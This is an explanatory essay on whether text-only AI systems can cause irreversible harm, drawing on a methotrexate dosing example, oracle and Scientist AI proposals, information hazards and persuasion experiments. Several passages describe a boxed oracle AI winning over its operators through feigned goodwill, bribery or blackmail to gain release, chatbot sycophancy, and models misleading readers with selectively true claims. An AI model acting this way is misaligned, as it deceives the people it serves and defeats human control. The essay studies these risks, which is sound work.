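# Irreversible harms from AI systems that only produce text

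## What it means for text to cause irreversible harm

A text-only system is an AI system that only produces text for a reader. It cannot itself run code, send messages or operate other software. The usual example is a chatbot that answers questions and has no access to anything else. An agent is an AI system connected to tools that let it act, for instance by running code, making purchases or sending messages. People who design oversight for AI (the checks by which people or institutions can detect, stop or reverse what a system does) often assume that text-only systems are safer than agents. They reason that a person reads the text before anything happens and that someone can correct a wrong statement. Whether this reasoning holds depends largely on what counts as correcting a statement.

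### One model, two kinds of system

The same language model can be a text-only system in one product and an agent in another, depending on the software around it. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's application sends the model a user's message, a list of available tools and the required format of each tool's inputs. The model's output may then contain a tool call, a structured block that names a tool and gives the inputs for it. The application runs the operation, such as querying a database or sending an email, and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call.

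A tool call is text, and it differs from the rest of the output only because surrounding software runs it as a command. Without that software, the same characters would only appear on a screen. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a model that can read a travel receipt but can submit it through the company's expense system only if it has the right tools. Knowing a model's name is therefore not enough to tell whether a system only produces text or can also take actions.

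The line between text-only systems and agents blurs in practice. Many chatbots can search the web, and a search is a tool call, so strictly speaking they are agents. But if the harm comes from what the user read in the answer, the search tool hardly matters to how it came about. A harder case is a model that has no tools but whose text still operates software, because a developer has written a short program that picks decisions out of its ordinary prose and acts on them. Anthropic advises developers who find themselves doing this to use a tool call instead.

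The chat interface itself may also contribute to harm. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) distinguishes language models from the chatbot interface and maps types of harm onto five classes of AI system. In this mapping, only chatbots built on language models are strongly associated with every type. The mapping is meant to explain the paper's focus on chatbots and includes no rates of harm, so it is weak evidence of how often harm occurs. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the danger begins only when a system is given tools.

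### The case for trusting text

The strongest argument for the assumption is that a text-only system can affect people only through a reader. The reader usually knows things the model does not, and she can check the label on the box, call a pharmacist or notice that the answer seems odd. She also has her own reasons for avoiding a bad outcome. Nothing outside the conversation changes until she chooses to act, and if the text is wrong, someone can easily correct it as often as necessary. An agent, by contrast, plans, acts and adjusts to the result in a loop, so it can complete a wrong step before anyone has read about it.

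The classic form of this argument comes from American free-speech law. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Anita Whitney, who had attended a meeting to organise a branch of the Communist Party. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote a separate opinion, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California (1927)*. He argued that "if there be time" to expose falsehood through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". He thought suppression was legitimate only against a serious evil so imminent that it might occur before there could be full discussion.

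Brandeis wanted to limit the state's power to punish political advocacy, and his argument applies only partly to a chatbot. Some of the audience for public speech will answer back, but when a chatbot answers a private question, nobody except the user is there to object. His condition that there be time for discussion to prevent the harm applies much better.

The contrast with agents is also less sharp than the argument requires. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, which is probably an overestimate, since the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Many agents therefore also have a person between the model and the world, and in both kinds of system the protection depends on whether that person is really checking.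 Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which is text and is hard to reverse because it has reached someone.

### Deleting a text, correcting a belief, undoing an act

A correction is a later statement, retraction or deletion that someone makes to undo the effect of an earlier text. It counts as a correction whether or not it succeeds, because three different things can need undoing.

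Deleting a text removes it from a screen or a server but leaves any copies and the reader's memory of it. If the text gave her a false belief, correcting that belief takes a new statement that reaches her and that she accepts. The new statement cannot by itself undo what she did while she held the false belief. It can at most prompt somebody to reverse those actions, if they can be reversed.

The argument that better words can correct harmful ones is about what a reader believes. It extends to the effects of her actions only if she has not acted yet or someone can undo what she did.

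### Restoring, repairing slowly and paying

Irreversible harm is harm after which no feasible measure can restore the earlier state, even if money can compensate for it. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Anyone who calls a harm irreversible therefore has to specify which earlier state they want to restore, and the loss has to be serious enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent, but Sunstein sees no case for special precautions against it.

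Reversible and irreversible harms are not sharply divided. People can replant a forest, but it takes money and decades. Sunstein suggests that there may be a continuum, where the useful question is how much restoration would cost. In one of his interpretations, "irreversible" includes anything extremely difficult to restore on a relevant timescale. For harm from text, it is better to distinguish slow or expensive recovery from no recovery, because calling both irreversible would make it too easy to prove that text can cause irreversible harm. A patient who goes home well after three weeks in hospital has suffered a real, perhaps grave, harm, but she has recovered her health.

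Compensation is different again. Money restores a loss of money: a bank that refunds a wrong charge has put the customer back where she was, near enough. For most other losses, payment offers a substitute. Sunstein makes the point with species, beaches, friendships and children, which people do not value on the same scale as cash even though they accept trade-offs that involve them. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that a remedy may exist and still not be enough, or that outsiders may never be able to tell whether it is. A harm for which money is the only remedy therefore counts as irreversible, however large the cheque. (Sunstein also draws on the economics of keeping options open, a formal account of when to wait before a choice that nobody can take back.)

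### A wrong dose

Doctors prescribe low doses of methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis. Patients take it once a week, which is an unusual schedule for a tablet, and those who take it every day by mistake can die. The drug blocks an enzyme that cells need to make DNA, so it does the most damage in the mouth, skin and bone marrow, where cells divide quickly.

Suppose a woman with a new prescription for 10 mg of methotrexate a week asks a text-only chatbot how often to take her tablets, and it answers "once a day". This example may make chatbots look less reliable than they are. *Evaluation of the Performance of Large Language Models* describes a study in which Coskun and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, 23 questions about methotrexate and found all the answers correct. Chatbots do worse on harder dosing questions. For *User Beware*, researchers asked six AI tools for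 drug doses for patients with kidney impairment. Agreement with the primary literature ranged from 94.3% for OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, to 27.9% for Google's Gemini, and the answers often changed when a user repeated the same prompt.

Someone notices the error after one minute, when the woman has read the answer but swallowed nothing. A plain correction is enough, because she then believes "once a week" and has not acted on the error. Deleting the message would not help, because she would still remember it but could no longer compare it with the box.

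After one day, her first tablet was still correct because she was due her weekly dose, so the error begins with the second. If she has just taken that one, she cannot undo it, but lasting harm is still unlikely. *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* (London, Frasier and colleagues, 2026) cites a group of 54 patients who had made errors with oral methotrexate. None of them developed organ dysfunction below a total of 37.5 mg, or with fewer than three consecutive days of tablets. Fifty-four patients are too few to rule out a rare bad outcome, but she has taken 20 mg over two days, which is below both thresholds. Correcting her belief now prevents the third tablet, and her body clears the drug she has already taken.

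The patient whom London and colleagues treated themselves had gone further. She was 68 and had taken 15 mg a day for five days. She went to hospital with nausea and mouth ulcers and spent four days there on fluids and leucovorin, a drug that bypasses the enzyme block. Her symptoms resolved, and she had no serious bone marrow damage. Returning her to her earlier state took hospital treatment, and telling her the right dose would not have been enough.

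After a month, the imaginary patient has taken about 30 tablets, or 300 mg. *Low serum level and chronic toxicity for methotrexate. Case Report* describes a woman with the same history, who took 10 mg daily for a month while abroad and whose error was discovered when she returned to Qatar. Correcting the belief is as easy after a month as it was at the start, but it only prevents further doses.

What happens to her next depends as much on her body as on anyone's efforts. *A decade of Australian methotrexate dosing errors* (Cairns, Brown and colleagues, 2016) found seven deaths in coroners' records among patients who had mistakenly taken the drug daily for 3 to 10 consecutive days. Their median age was 78. Calls to Australian poisons centres over roughly the same years included people who had taken it daily for weeks, and in one case for 180 days. So by the end of the month, the woman may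 be in hospital facing a slow recovery, or she may have died. If she died, a court might award her family damages, but that would not reverse her death.

### Time to correct

What changed between the minute and the month was how much of the available time had gone. The time to correct is the interval between a text reaching its reader and its effect becoming permanent. Call it T. Let D be the time until somebody notices the error, and C the further time that a correction needs to reach the reader and take effect. The correction prevents irreversible harm only if

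D + C < T.

Assuming that text is safe means assuming that this inequality nearly always holds. For a text-only system, C is often tiny because a correction takes only one more message, and much of the confidence in "more speech" seems to rest on that. D gets less attention. Only the woman saw the chatbot's answer, so discovery depends on her looking at the box, seeing a pharmacist or falling ill. The patient described by London and colleagues first had symptoms on day six, yet Cairns and colleagues found that three days of tablets can be fatal. For the frailest patients, waiting for symptoms and then only stopping the tablets is too late, though prompt treatment might still save them.

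In this example, delay probably matters more than the concentration of the drug in the blood at any one moment. Chan and Buckley (2016) judged that toxicity is likely to depend more on how long exposure lasts, in *A decade of Australian methotrexate dosing errors*, a letter replying to a study of the same title.

T varies enormously and depends on more than the text. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he began to hallucinate within a day. His psychosis improved over a three-week admission, and two weeks after discharge he was stable without medication. His error went unnoticed for three months, which was still shorter than T, whereas three days can be too long with methotrexate.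 His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows what text he read, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but gave no specific health warning. A reader cannot look up T in advance, and neither can the company that runs the chatbot, which may not know her age, the state of her kidneys or whether she has already opened the box.

### Five routes to lasting harm

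Besides harming the reader's own body, as a wrong dose does, text can have lasting effects in several other ways, and D, C and T differ among them. An answer can disclose a secret or a dangerous method, and no later statement can make the reader forget it. Text can persuade people of something false, and a correction may not fully reverse the change in their beliefs or behaviour. Conversation can cause emotional harm, particularly with a companion chatbot (one used for an ongoing personal relationship), and a reader in distress may injure themselves or someone else. A false statement can defame a named person among people who never see the retraction. Text can also cause harm through downstream use, when software, another model or an official acts on it, sometimes before anyone has checked whether it is true.

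## Theoretical arguments for and against the safety of a text channel

Years before most people had used a chatbot, AI theorists were debating whether to restrict a very powerful AI to answering questions. They worried more about a machine that could outthink people and escape their control than about wrong doses. But their proposals also rely on the idea that an answer does nothing until somebody acts on it.

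### Tool, oracle and scientist

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-directed, would not recommend donations to the institute, which worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. He complained, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

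In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely results and the alternatives that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can replace execution with a summary. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all modern software.

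That replacement is where tool AI relies on text being harmless. Karnofsky trusted the text because a tool has no overall aim and so no reason to trick anyone. He accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, so his claim is narrower than the assumption that text is safe. It rules out deliberate deception but leaves users to catch ordinary errors. A driver who knows the town can spot a bad route, but the woman who asked about methotrexate lacked the knowledge to check the answer she got.

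In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an "oracle AI" that affects the world only by answering questions. They allowed that it might have flawed goals, so its safety has to come from confinement and other controls. Confinement is enough only if it still limits an answer's effects after someone has read it. They did not accept that it does, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

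In the most developed proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a machine designed to have no goals, which they call Scientist AI. One component generates causal theories, and another returns the probability that a given answer to a question is true. They describe agency as a matter of degree with three ingredients: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and almost no affordances beyond reporting probabilities.

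The paper counts such a report as almost no action, which assumes that text is harmless. But it does not rely entirely on that assumption. It concedes that answers affect the world through users who act on them, and that this would be worrying if the system had goals of its own. It therefore focuses mainly on the system's training.

Today's chatbots do not fit these designs well. Bengio and colleagues point out that a language model which only imitates the distribution of human text is not goal-directed in their sense, but that developers usually train it to be goal-directed afterwards. In the most common method, people rate answers and training favours the kinds they rate highly, so the model is rewarded for the effect its text has on a reader. In a follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite sycophancy, a model's tendency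 to tell users what they want to hear, as a present-day example of the problem, because it can validate a vulnerable user's dangerous beliefs. Karnofsky's argument that a tool has no reason to mislead is therefore much weaker for a chatbot than for a route planner.

### Answers that steer their readers

A capable tool that summarises a calculation could mislead its user even if nobody designed it to deceive. The same calculation can be described in countless ways, so somebody has to program a rule for choosing among them. A rule that favours accurate beliefs in the user will also favour predictions that come true because she heard them. A rule that favours good outcomes may select a falsehood that happens to lead to one, and a rule that favours her satisfaction may select flattery.

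Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. He thought, though not with high confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out, so programmers could have the machine display the list and the scores. This helps as long as a person can check them. But a chess program's full reason for recommending a pawn move may be a tree of billions of positions. A biologist may be able to confirm that a recommended DNA sequence will yield a working drug only by making the drug, which means acting on the answer before checking it. People can still reject answers they cannot check, but they have no good basis for deciding which ones to reject.

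In the more dramatic version of the objection, the oracle has its own goals. Even if the box is perfect, the oracle could use its answers to win over the people who run it, through feigned goodwill, bribery or blackmail. Its answers could also have effects outside the box that eventually lead to its release. The strength of this objection depends on how persuasive such a system would be. Nobody knew that in 2012, though later experiments have measured how persuasive existing models are.

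Defenders also have to explain why people would keep having someone read the system's output before anything is done with it. Asking a person takes time, and a lot of software already acts without asking. A car's stability control, for example, brakes a wheel without waiting for the driver's approval. Karnofsky addressed a related worry, that people would build agents to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore other safety theories too, and that the right response was security against unsafe launches. That is a fair answer to the group he was criticising, but in giving it he concedes that "text-only" describes how people currently use a system, which they can change. Bengio and colleagues make the same concession about Scientist AI. A user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding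 the result back in.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A question-answerer can also shape the world it is asked about without any error or trickery. Suppose the public trusts an oracle, and someone asks it how likely a certain bank is to fail this month. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure really is 5%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99%. Write f(q) for the chance of failure after the oracle has published q. A published forecast is accurate when

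q = f(q),

and in this example both 0.05 and 0.99 satisfy the equation. Accuracy alone does not determine which the oracle should publish.

Scoring can make this worse. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the concern that judging oracles on predictive accuracy gives them an incentive to make the world more predictable. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For an accurate forecast the average score is q(1 − q), or 0.0475 for the calm month and 0.0099 for the bank run. A training process that selected for low error after publication would therefore favour the forecast that destroys the bank. Correction would not help, because that forecast was true.

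Bengio and colleagues reply that such consequences should play no part in training. They would train Scientist AI on a fixed dataset, with no feedback about the effects of its published answers. Users could then ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that the system's output will be deleted unread. In the bank example, this gives a single probability for a world without the forecast. To help decide whether to publish that probability, they suggest running a second copy of the system to estimate whether revealing it would cause harm.

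The method is unfinished. According to an overview from LawZero, the organisation building the system, a predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, while one that takes it into account may acquire an incentive to use it. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, favours asking during training what the probability of an event would be if the answer were q, for several values of q. In the bank example, this means learning f without rewarding any point on it. The paper says that ensuring the system evaluates these hypothetical cases accurately is an open problem. Rob Wiblin, introducing an April 2026 interview with Bengio, mentioned critics who doubt that the approach would be technically solid in practice or ready in time to matter.

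By 2026 the defenders were treating the release of an answer as an action that needs its own check. In the design that Bengio and colleagues describe that year, the system calculates the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of a specified harm if it answers and if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds by more than a threshold. Suppose the harm has a probability of 0.001 if the system stays silent and 0.01 if it answers. The difference in log-odds is about 2.3, so the system would withhold the answer with a threshold of 2 but release it with a threshold of 3.

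They then prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this check. The proof covers hidden goals that arise within the predictor. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as a wrong dose, or misuse by people, such as a user seeking a dangerous recipe. It also measures harm by what the system could reasonably predict from its data, so the check can miss a hazard that the data do not reveal.

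### Knowledge that nobody can take back

A recipe for something harmful is dangerous because it is correct. In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He notes that people commonly presume knowledge and truth to be good, and argues that information hazards are easy to overlook because they are often subtler than physical threats. Brandeis's remedy of more speech does not work here, because it relies on exposing falsehoods and the information is true.

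Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can be dangerous. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, create what he calls a data hazard. An idea hazard arises from a general idea alone, and an attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already known. A chatbot that gives only published facts can therefore still add danger by picking out the important ones, and a refusal can add danger if it reveals which detail was worth hiding.

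Shared knowledge is hard to withdraw because a person who tells someone a fact cannot take it back. The recipient can tell others, and nobody can inspect their memories to confirm that they have forgotten it. A notice asking people to disregard the fact will probably repeat it or point to it. The reader's knowledge becomes permanent almost as soon as she understands the text, so the time available for correction, T, is close to zero and no correction is fast enough.

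This makes the knowledge irreversible, but the harm may still be preventable if someone can make the knowledge useless before anyone uses it. If a chatbot reveals a password, the owner can change it. A software company can fix a disclosed flaw, although customers who do not install the update stay exposed. Nobody can change a pathogen's sequence to make the published version useless, so prevention has to rely on controlling materials and equipment or on preparing treatments.

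There are also good reasons not to withhold every fact that could do harm. The same description of a software flaw helps both the attacker and the engineer who repairs it, and some dangerous facts are in any library. A fact can fit Bostrom's definition even if its benefits outweigh the risk. Fornasiere and colleagues hope that Scientist AI will have no goals at all, but they still propose limits for a public version. Users could not ask how an agent would behave, for example what an expert chemist would do to make LSD, and another copy of the system would filter out questions likely to cause significant harm.

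### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of land when the value of preserving it is still uncertain. Development rules out preservation, while waiting keeps both choices open until more is known. They showed that the expected benefits of the irreversible choice should therefore be reduced to account for the lost option, even if the decision-maker is not risk-averse. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, Claude Henry similarly found that people who replace an uncertain future with its average outcome will make irreversible choices too readily.

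To apply this to a text, suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer is worth 10 to its reader. It has a 0.05 probability of being harmful, and the harm is 20 if someone can retract the answer in time, or 500 if nobody can. Waiting means a loss of 3 but reveals whether the answer is harmful, for instance because a pharmacist reads it first. A harmful answer then never reaches the reader.

| Choice | Text is harmless (0.95) | Text is harmful (0.05) | Expected value |
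|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now, retractable | 10 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 9 |
| Answer now, not retractable | 10 | 10 − 500 = −490 | −15 |
| Wait, then answer if harmless | 10 − 3 = 7 | −3 | 6.5 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering at once is the best choice if the text can be retracted, because the check loses more value than it saves, but it is the worst choice in the table if the text cannot be retracted. The text is equally likely to be harmful in both cases, and only the size of the loss differs. For a loss of L, answering at once is worth 10 − 0.05L and waiting is worth 6.5, so waiting is better when L is above 70.

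A developer who compared answering immediately only with never answering would choose to answer whenever L is below 200. For losses between 70 and 200, this developer would miss the better option of checking first. Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified this mistake.

More generally, if an answer is worth b, waiting reduces the value by w and the text is harmful with probability p, the break-even loss is b + w/p. The rarer the harm, the larger the loss must be before waiting is better. With a loss of 500, answering at once is best only if fewer than about 0.6% of such texts are harmful. The probability is presumably far lower for a question about the capital of Peru, so such a question should be answered at once.

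The calculation overstates the value of waiting because it assumes that the check always finds the harm. If the check catches only half of the harmful texts and raises no false alarms, then with a loss of 500, waiting is worth −5.75, which is better than answering at once but worse than never answering. Waiting is worth more than refusing only if the check catches more than about 74% of harmful texts. Some harms are hard to catch because a sentence that is harmless to most people may be dangerous to one reader for reasons the checker cannot see.

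Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If someone asks whether to take a poisoned child to hospital, the child may die because of the delay, and the loss from waiting is then far greater than 3. Under the economic argument, the better choice is the one that closes off fewer options, and refusing sometimes closes off more than answering, even when the stakes are high.

### Counting readers as part of the world

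AI researchers have tried to build a similar caution into agents. A robot told to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention the vase. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a general penalty for such side effects in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). The penalty depends on how easily the agent could still bring about each possible state of the world, compared with how easily it could have done so after doing nothing.

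Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, smaller if the journey takes many steps, and 0 if the agent can never get there. If the agent's action leads to state s and inaction would have led to s′, the penalty is the average, over every possible state y, of

max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

The agent gets a small penalty for moving the vase because it can move it back. It gets a larger one for breaking the vase because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. Krakovna and colleagues compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, because comparing it with the starting state can lead an agent to interfere with other people. In one of their test scenarios, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, and an agent meant to preserve the starting state has an incentive to stop them.

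If the "state" includes only physical objects, an answer on a screen changes almost nothing, so a text-only system has a penalty of about zero at the moment it answers. This expresses mathematically the assumption that text has little effect on the world. The penalty changes if the state also includes what readers know and believe.

If a reader knows none of N separate facts and never forgets what she learns, all 2^N combinations of knowledge are reachable. Once an answer teaches her one fact, she can never reach the half of those combinations that lack it, so if reachability is simply 1 or 0, the penalty is 1/2. The penalty is the same for a museum's opening hours and the recipe for a nerve agent, so although the measure now captures the irreversible effects of text, it doesn't help someone decide what to withhold.

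A general penalty on irreversible changes would also penalize harmless text, because a reader who learns something cannot go back to not knowing it. Sunstein's example of a couple in Greece raises the same problem, since no July can be lived again. Designers could give more weight to the states that matter, but they would then have to decide which kinds of ignorance are worth preserving. That would undercut one attraction of a general penalty, which was that designers would not have to list everything they cared about.

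The measure also leaves out part of what makes dangerous knowledge dangerous. Because of the zero in the formula, the penalty covers only states that become harder to reach, not those that become easier. A recipe that lets its reader do something terrible makes new states reachable, and the formula adds no penalty for them. A variant could penalise gains in reachability as well as losses, but it would then penalise a first aid lesson too.

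The comparison with inaction is useful for judging disclosure because it accounts for what the reader would have learned anyway. If she would have found the same recipe in a library that afternoon, her knowledge soon becomes the same in both cases, and little of the penalty remains. The same idea underlies uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The comparison requires a guess about what each reader would have done without the answer.

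False beliefs fit the original formula better than true ones do. If a correction fully restores what a reader believed before, the error is reversible, like moving a vase that can be put back. If part of the error survives every correction, the reader cannot return to some earlier states of belief, and the penalty should reflect that. Researchers have to measure how much of the error lasts in actual readers, because the formula cannot determine it.

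## Randomised experiments on persuasion and correction

Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments that randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot that argues for a view, and others to talk to one that discusses something neutral or argues for the opposite view. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference in their beliefs comes from the conversation. The researchers have mostly wanted to know how much a chatbot can change people's beliefs. For irreversible harm, it matters more whether the new belief lasts and whether anyone can undo it.

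Persistence is the share of an effect on belief or behaviour that remains at follow-up. If E(0) is the gap between the groups straight after the conversation and E(t) is the gap at time t, persistence is E(t)/E(0).

### A correction under ideal conditions

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of correction. It reports four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated its likelihood again.

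Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards through extra training, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. Study 2 used the ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards in place, and belief still rose by 11.9 points.

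Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then received a correction. They read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they had probably seen false claims. Then they talked to a second chatbot, which rebutted those claims one by one. In Study 1 belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level. One participant in Study 2 began 49% confident that the government was spreading "chemtrails" to control behaviour, rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the second.

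This is good evidence that people can give up a false belief soon after a chatbot has talked them into it. But few corrections outside an experiment will have the same advantages. No one had a rebuttal ready for the woman who asked about methotrexate, for example. In the experiment, the correction came immediately, before anyone had left the session or acted on the belief. It reached everyone who had been exposed, because the researchers knew who they were. The second chatbot also had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the first chatbot's instructions, so it could rebut the specific claims made. The time to notice the error, D, was zero, and the time for the correction to take effect, C, was a few minutes.

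Participants gave their last rating straight after the correction, so the experiment does not show whether the correction's effect lasted. It also does not show how long the false belief would have lasted without correction, because the researchers, for good ethical reasons, corrected everyone before they left.

### Retracted claims that keep their influence

Older research gives some reason to doubt that a correction always works so completely. A false claim can keep shaping people's reasoning after someone has explicitly retracted it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that even detailed corrections rarely remove the effect entirely. Corrections work better when they replace the false explanation with another one. Suppose people hear that a restaurant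 closed because of food poisoning and later hear that this was untrue. If they are given no other reason for the closure, the food poisoning may still affect what they say about the place. If the retraction adds that a pipe burst, they no longer need the food poisoning to explain why the restaurant closed.

The corrective chatbot could supply such replacements, which may partly explain why it did so well. For example, it told the man worried about chemtrails that the trails are often contrails. The two lines of research may also measure different things. Costello and colleagues asked people to rate a statement after the correction, whereas the continued influence effect concerns the inferences people draw. Someone could sincerely rate the food poisoning story as false and still choose another restaurant.

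A correction also has to address what the person believes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, note that ordinary corrections of conspiracy theories have modest effects in meta-analyses, and that these effects often shrink or vanish among committed believers. To find out why chatbots do better, they ran two experiments with 2,193 adults and removed possible causes one at a time. The effect changed little when they halved the length of the chatbot's replies or told people in advance that it would try to change their minds. A single message tailored to the person's stated reasons also worked. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments. So a good correction can be short, but whoever writes it has to know what the reader believes and why, which for an error in a private conversation usually requires access to that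 conversation.

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, tested how long corrections last. They recruited 375 adults who believed myths about psychology, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. Some discussed their strongest myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some read a textbook passage about it, and the rest chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. The tailored conversation reduced belief more than the textbook did, and the difference remained after 10 days. By two months the two groups' beliefs had converged, but both groups still believed the myth less than the people who had chatted about something else. Corbett and Tangen also cite 2024 experiments in which a conversation with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later.

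These results are encouraging about corrections, but they concern true information that displaces an old belief. They do not show how long a new false belief lasts, or whether correcting one prevents the next. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged news items with and without a chatbot's help. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they used it, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small and compared people only with their own earlier scores, so something other than the chatbot may explain the decline. Still, it provides no evidence that being corrected makes readers quicker to notice errors themselves.

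### Misleading people with true statements

In Study 3, Costello and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This instruction cut the rise in conspiracy belief to 4.6 points, while the chatbot remained about as good as before at arguing against conspiracies. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model made no real attempt to and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for part of the reduction.

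In the rest, the chatbot did argue for the conspiracy, and its effect was 64% as large as the same model's without the truth instruction. An automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of its supporting claims as clearly false, compared with 22.8% without the instruction. It persuaded people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which the researchers call paltering. A correction that lists false claims and rebuts them does little against a text whose individual claims are mostly true.

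Study 4 tested four newer models with their normal safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised conspiracy belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Safeguards can therefore prevent much of this harm before any correction is needed, but in early 2026 only one of the four developers' safeguards did.

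In the same study, participants were also asked to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for it, the share rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. Apparently many people who had become more inclined to believe a conspiracy were still reluctant to endorse it publicly. The posts were hypothetical, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories. If the pattern holds for real posts, it limits how far a false belief spreads from one reader to others. It offers less protection to the reader herself, who may still act on the belief privately by skipping a vaccine or stopping a drug.

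### How much remains after weeks and months

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The humans included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 0–100 scale of agreement. The study also followed people for longer than any previous study had.

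The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims they read had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Readers' suspicion is therefore a weak way to detect errors, even after a quarter of an hour of close reading.

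In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people rated the same policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not the follow-up. Return rates were similar for the AI and human groups.

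Studies with shorter follow-ups have found that more of the effect lasts. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also used British political issues and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) includes a side experiment in which people were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

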